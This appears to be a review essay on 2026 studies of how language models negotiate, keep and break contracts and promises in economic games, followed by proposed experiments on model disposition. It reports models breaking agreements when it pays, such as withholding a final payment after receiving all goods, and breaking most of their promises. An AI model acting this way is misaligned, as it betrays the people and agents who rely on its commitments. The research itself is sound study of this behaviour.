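*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) removes enforcement altogether. A customer and a supplier negotiate a contract covering 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries, and only the partner's response deters either from breaking it. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. The researchers then gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and paired each model with a program that complied until betrayed.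 The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

The 90% figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol as customer. It typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the goods, when the supplier had no deliveries left to withhold. Yet it complied on 83% of its turns, about what a customer would score by skipping one payment in six. The model therefore looks more reliable when researchers count turns than when they count games.

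Breaches were just as common when contracts were easy to fulfill. The breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the prompt forbade unilateral breaches or said that the parties would deal with each other again, so a sentence in the prompt can achieve much of what enforcement does. The models earned less as a result.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares promises with enforced contracts. Two copies of a model cross a colored board, using a chip of the matching color for each square, and often need chips that only the other has. They can promise to use their chips for each other's later moves, but can break those promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of them and Qwen3-30B broke 94%. When agents could also negotiate a contract that software carried out, their average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The contract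 version also allowed up to eight extra turns of negotiation, so the increase doesn't come from enforcement alone.

Negotiation and enforcement together can even do harm. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, Wyse and colleagues found that both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract in code, and 46% with a contract in ordinary language that another model interpreted and enforced. Agents with ordinary-language contracts made fewer of the additional trades they needed, often because they thought the contract had already covered everything.

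In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models departed from public announcements in 56.6% of scenarios across six one-shot games. This figure includes cases where an agent broke its word by cooperating, so it is not a defection rate. The researchers wrote the announcements, and models may have departed from them more often than they would from a plan they had proposed or voted for.

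Agents can also fail to honor an agreement without meaning to cheat. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a judge model found abandoned agreements in 41.7% of the rounds in which agents overdrew a resource. The paper suggests that agents failed to connect what they had agreed with the decision they were making. In *TradeWar* (2026), a broad verbal deal between two countries barely reduced the shortfall in one country's exports, from 0.24 to 0.21, because it never became a valid tariff or export term. A narrower deal that the software could execute reduced the shortfall to 0.10. People may be no more dependable. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that human players in a conquest game with non-binding deals were significantly less reliable partners than language models.

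Researchers could separate the two effects by running CoopEval's games under four conditions: no contract, a non-binding contract chosen by the agents' vote, a binding contract written by the experimenter, and a binding contract chosen by the agents' vote. If the experimenter's contract worked as well as the agents' own binding contract, the vote would be unnecessary. If the non-binding contract also raised cooperation in one-shot games, the models would be keeping agreements against their own interest.

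### Calculation or disposition

After both players sign the contract in the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent and a generous one make the same move, so high cooperation under a contract is not evidence that a model cares about the other player. The same models that defected almost every time in the plain games cooperated under contracts, and most often said they did so to maximize their own points.

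GPT-4o's results also suggest that contract scores measure how well a model calculates. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the most cooperative of the six models, but with contracts it earned the least, at 0.45 on the same scale. A model's score under contracts also includes payments from others, which is how Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning reached 1.14, more than it would earn if everyone cooperated.

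Calculating well is still useful because an agent has to design a contract that removes the temptation to defect, recognize a good one among several proposals, and act on it. Someone who runs a market and can enforce contracts may not care whether agents cooperate for selfish reasons.

Behavior around contracts may also reveal something about disposition, because agents choose the terms before a contract binds them. In one version of Wyse and colleagues' game, agents negotiated over how many points each would give the other for reaching the goal. On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, only one player received points under the contract in 39% of games, and in 74% of games between the Qwen models. Claude Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74% of its negotiations, compared with 39% for the other models. But hard bargaining may reflect skill as much as selfishness, and an appeal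 to fairness may be a tactic.

Generosity and error can also look alike. In CoopEval's public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. But the reported average and margin of error would also fit two ordinary repeats of about 1.5 points and one in which Claude lost 0.4, so a single bad contract may explain the result.

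A contract could test disposition more directly if signing it helped only the other player. Suppose the contract keeps the 2-point transfer from a lone defector and also requires Row to give Column 1 point whatever happens. Cooperating is still the dominant move for anyone who has signed. If both sign, Row ends with 1 point and Column with 3, whereas if either refuses and both defect, each gets 1. By signing, Row can therefore raise Column's score by 2 points without lowering its own. If the fixed transfer were 1.5 points, signing would lower Row's score by half a point and raise Column's by 2.5.

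A model that signed both contracts as Row would appear to value the other player's earnings. To test whether it signs every contract it is offered, the researcher could add a third that also takes half a point from Row but gives Column nothing extra. A model that signed the second contract and refused the third would be giving up points to help the other player.
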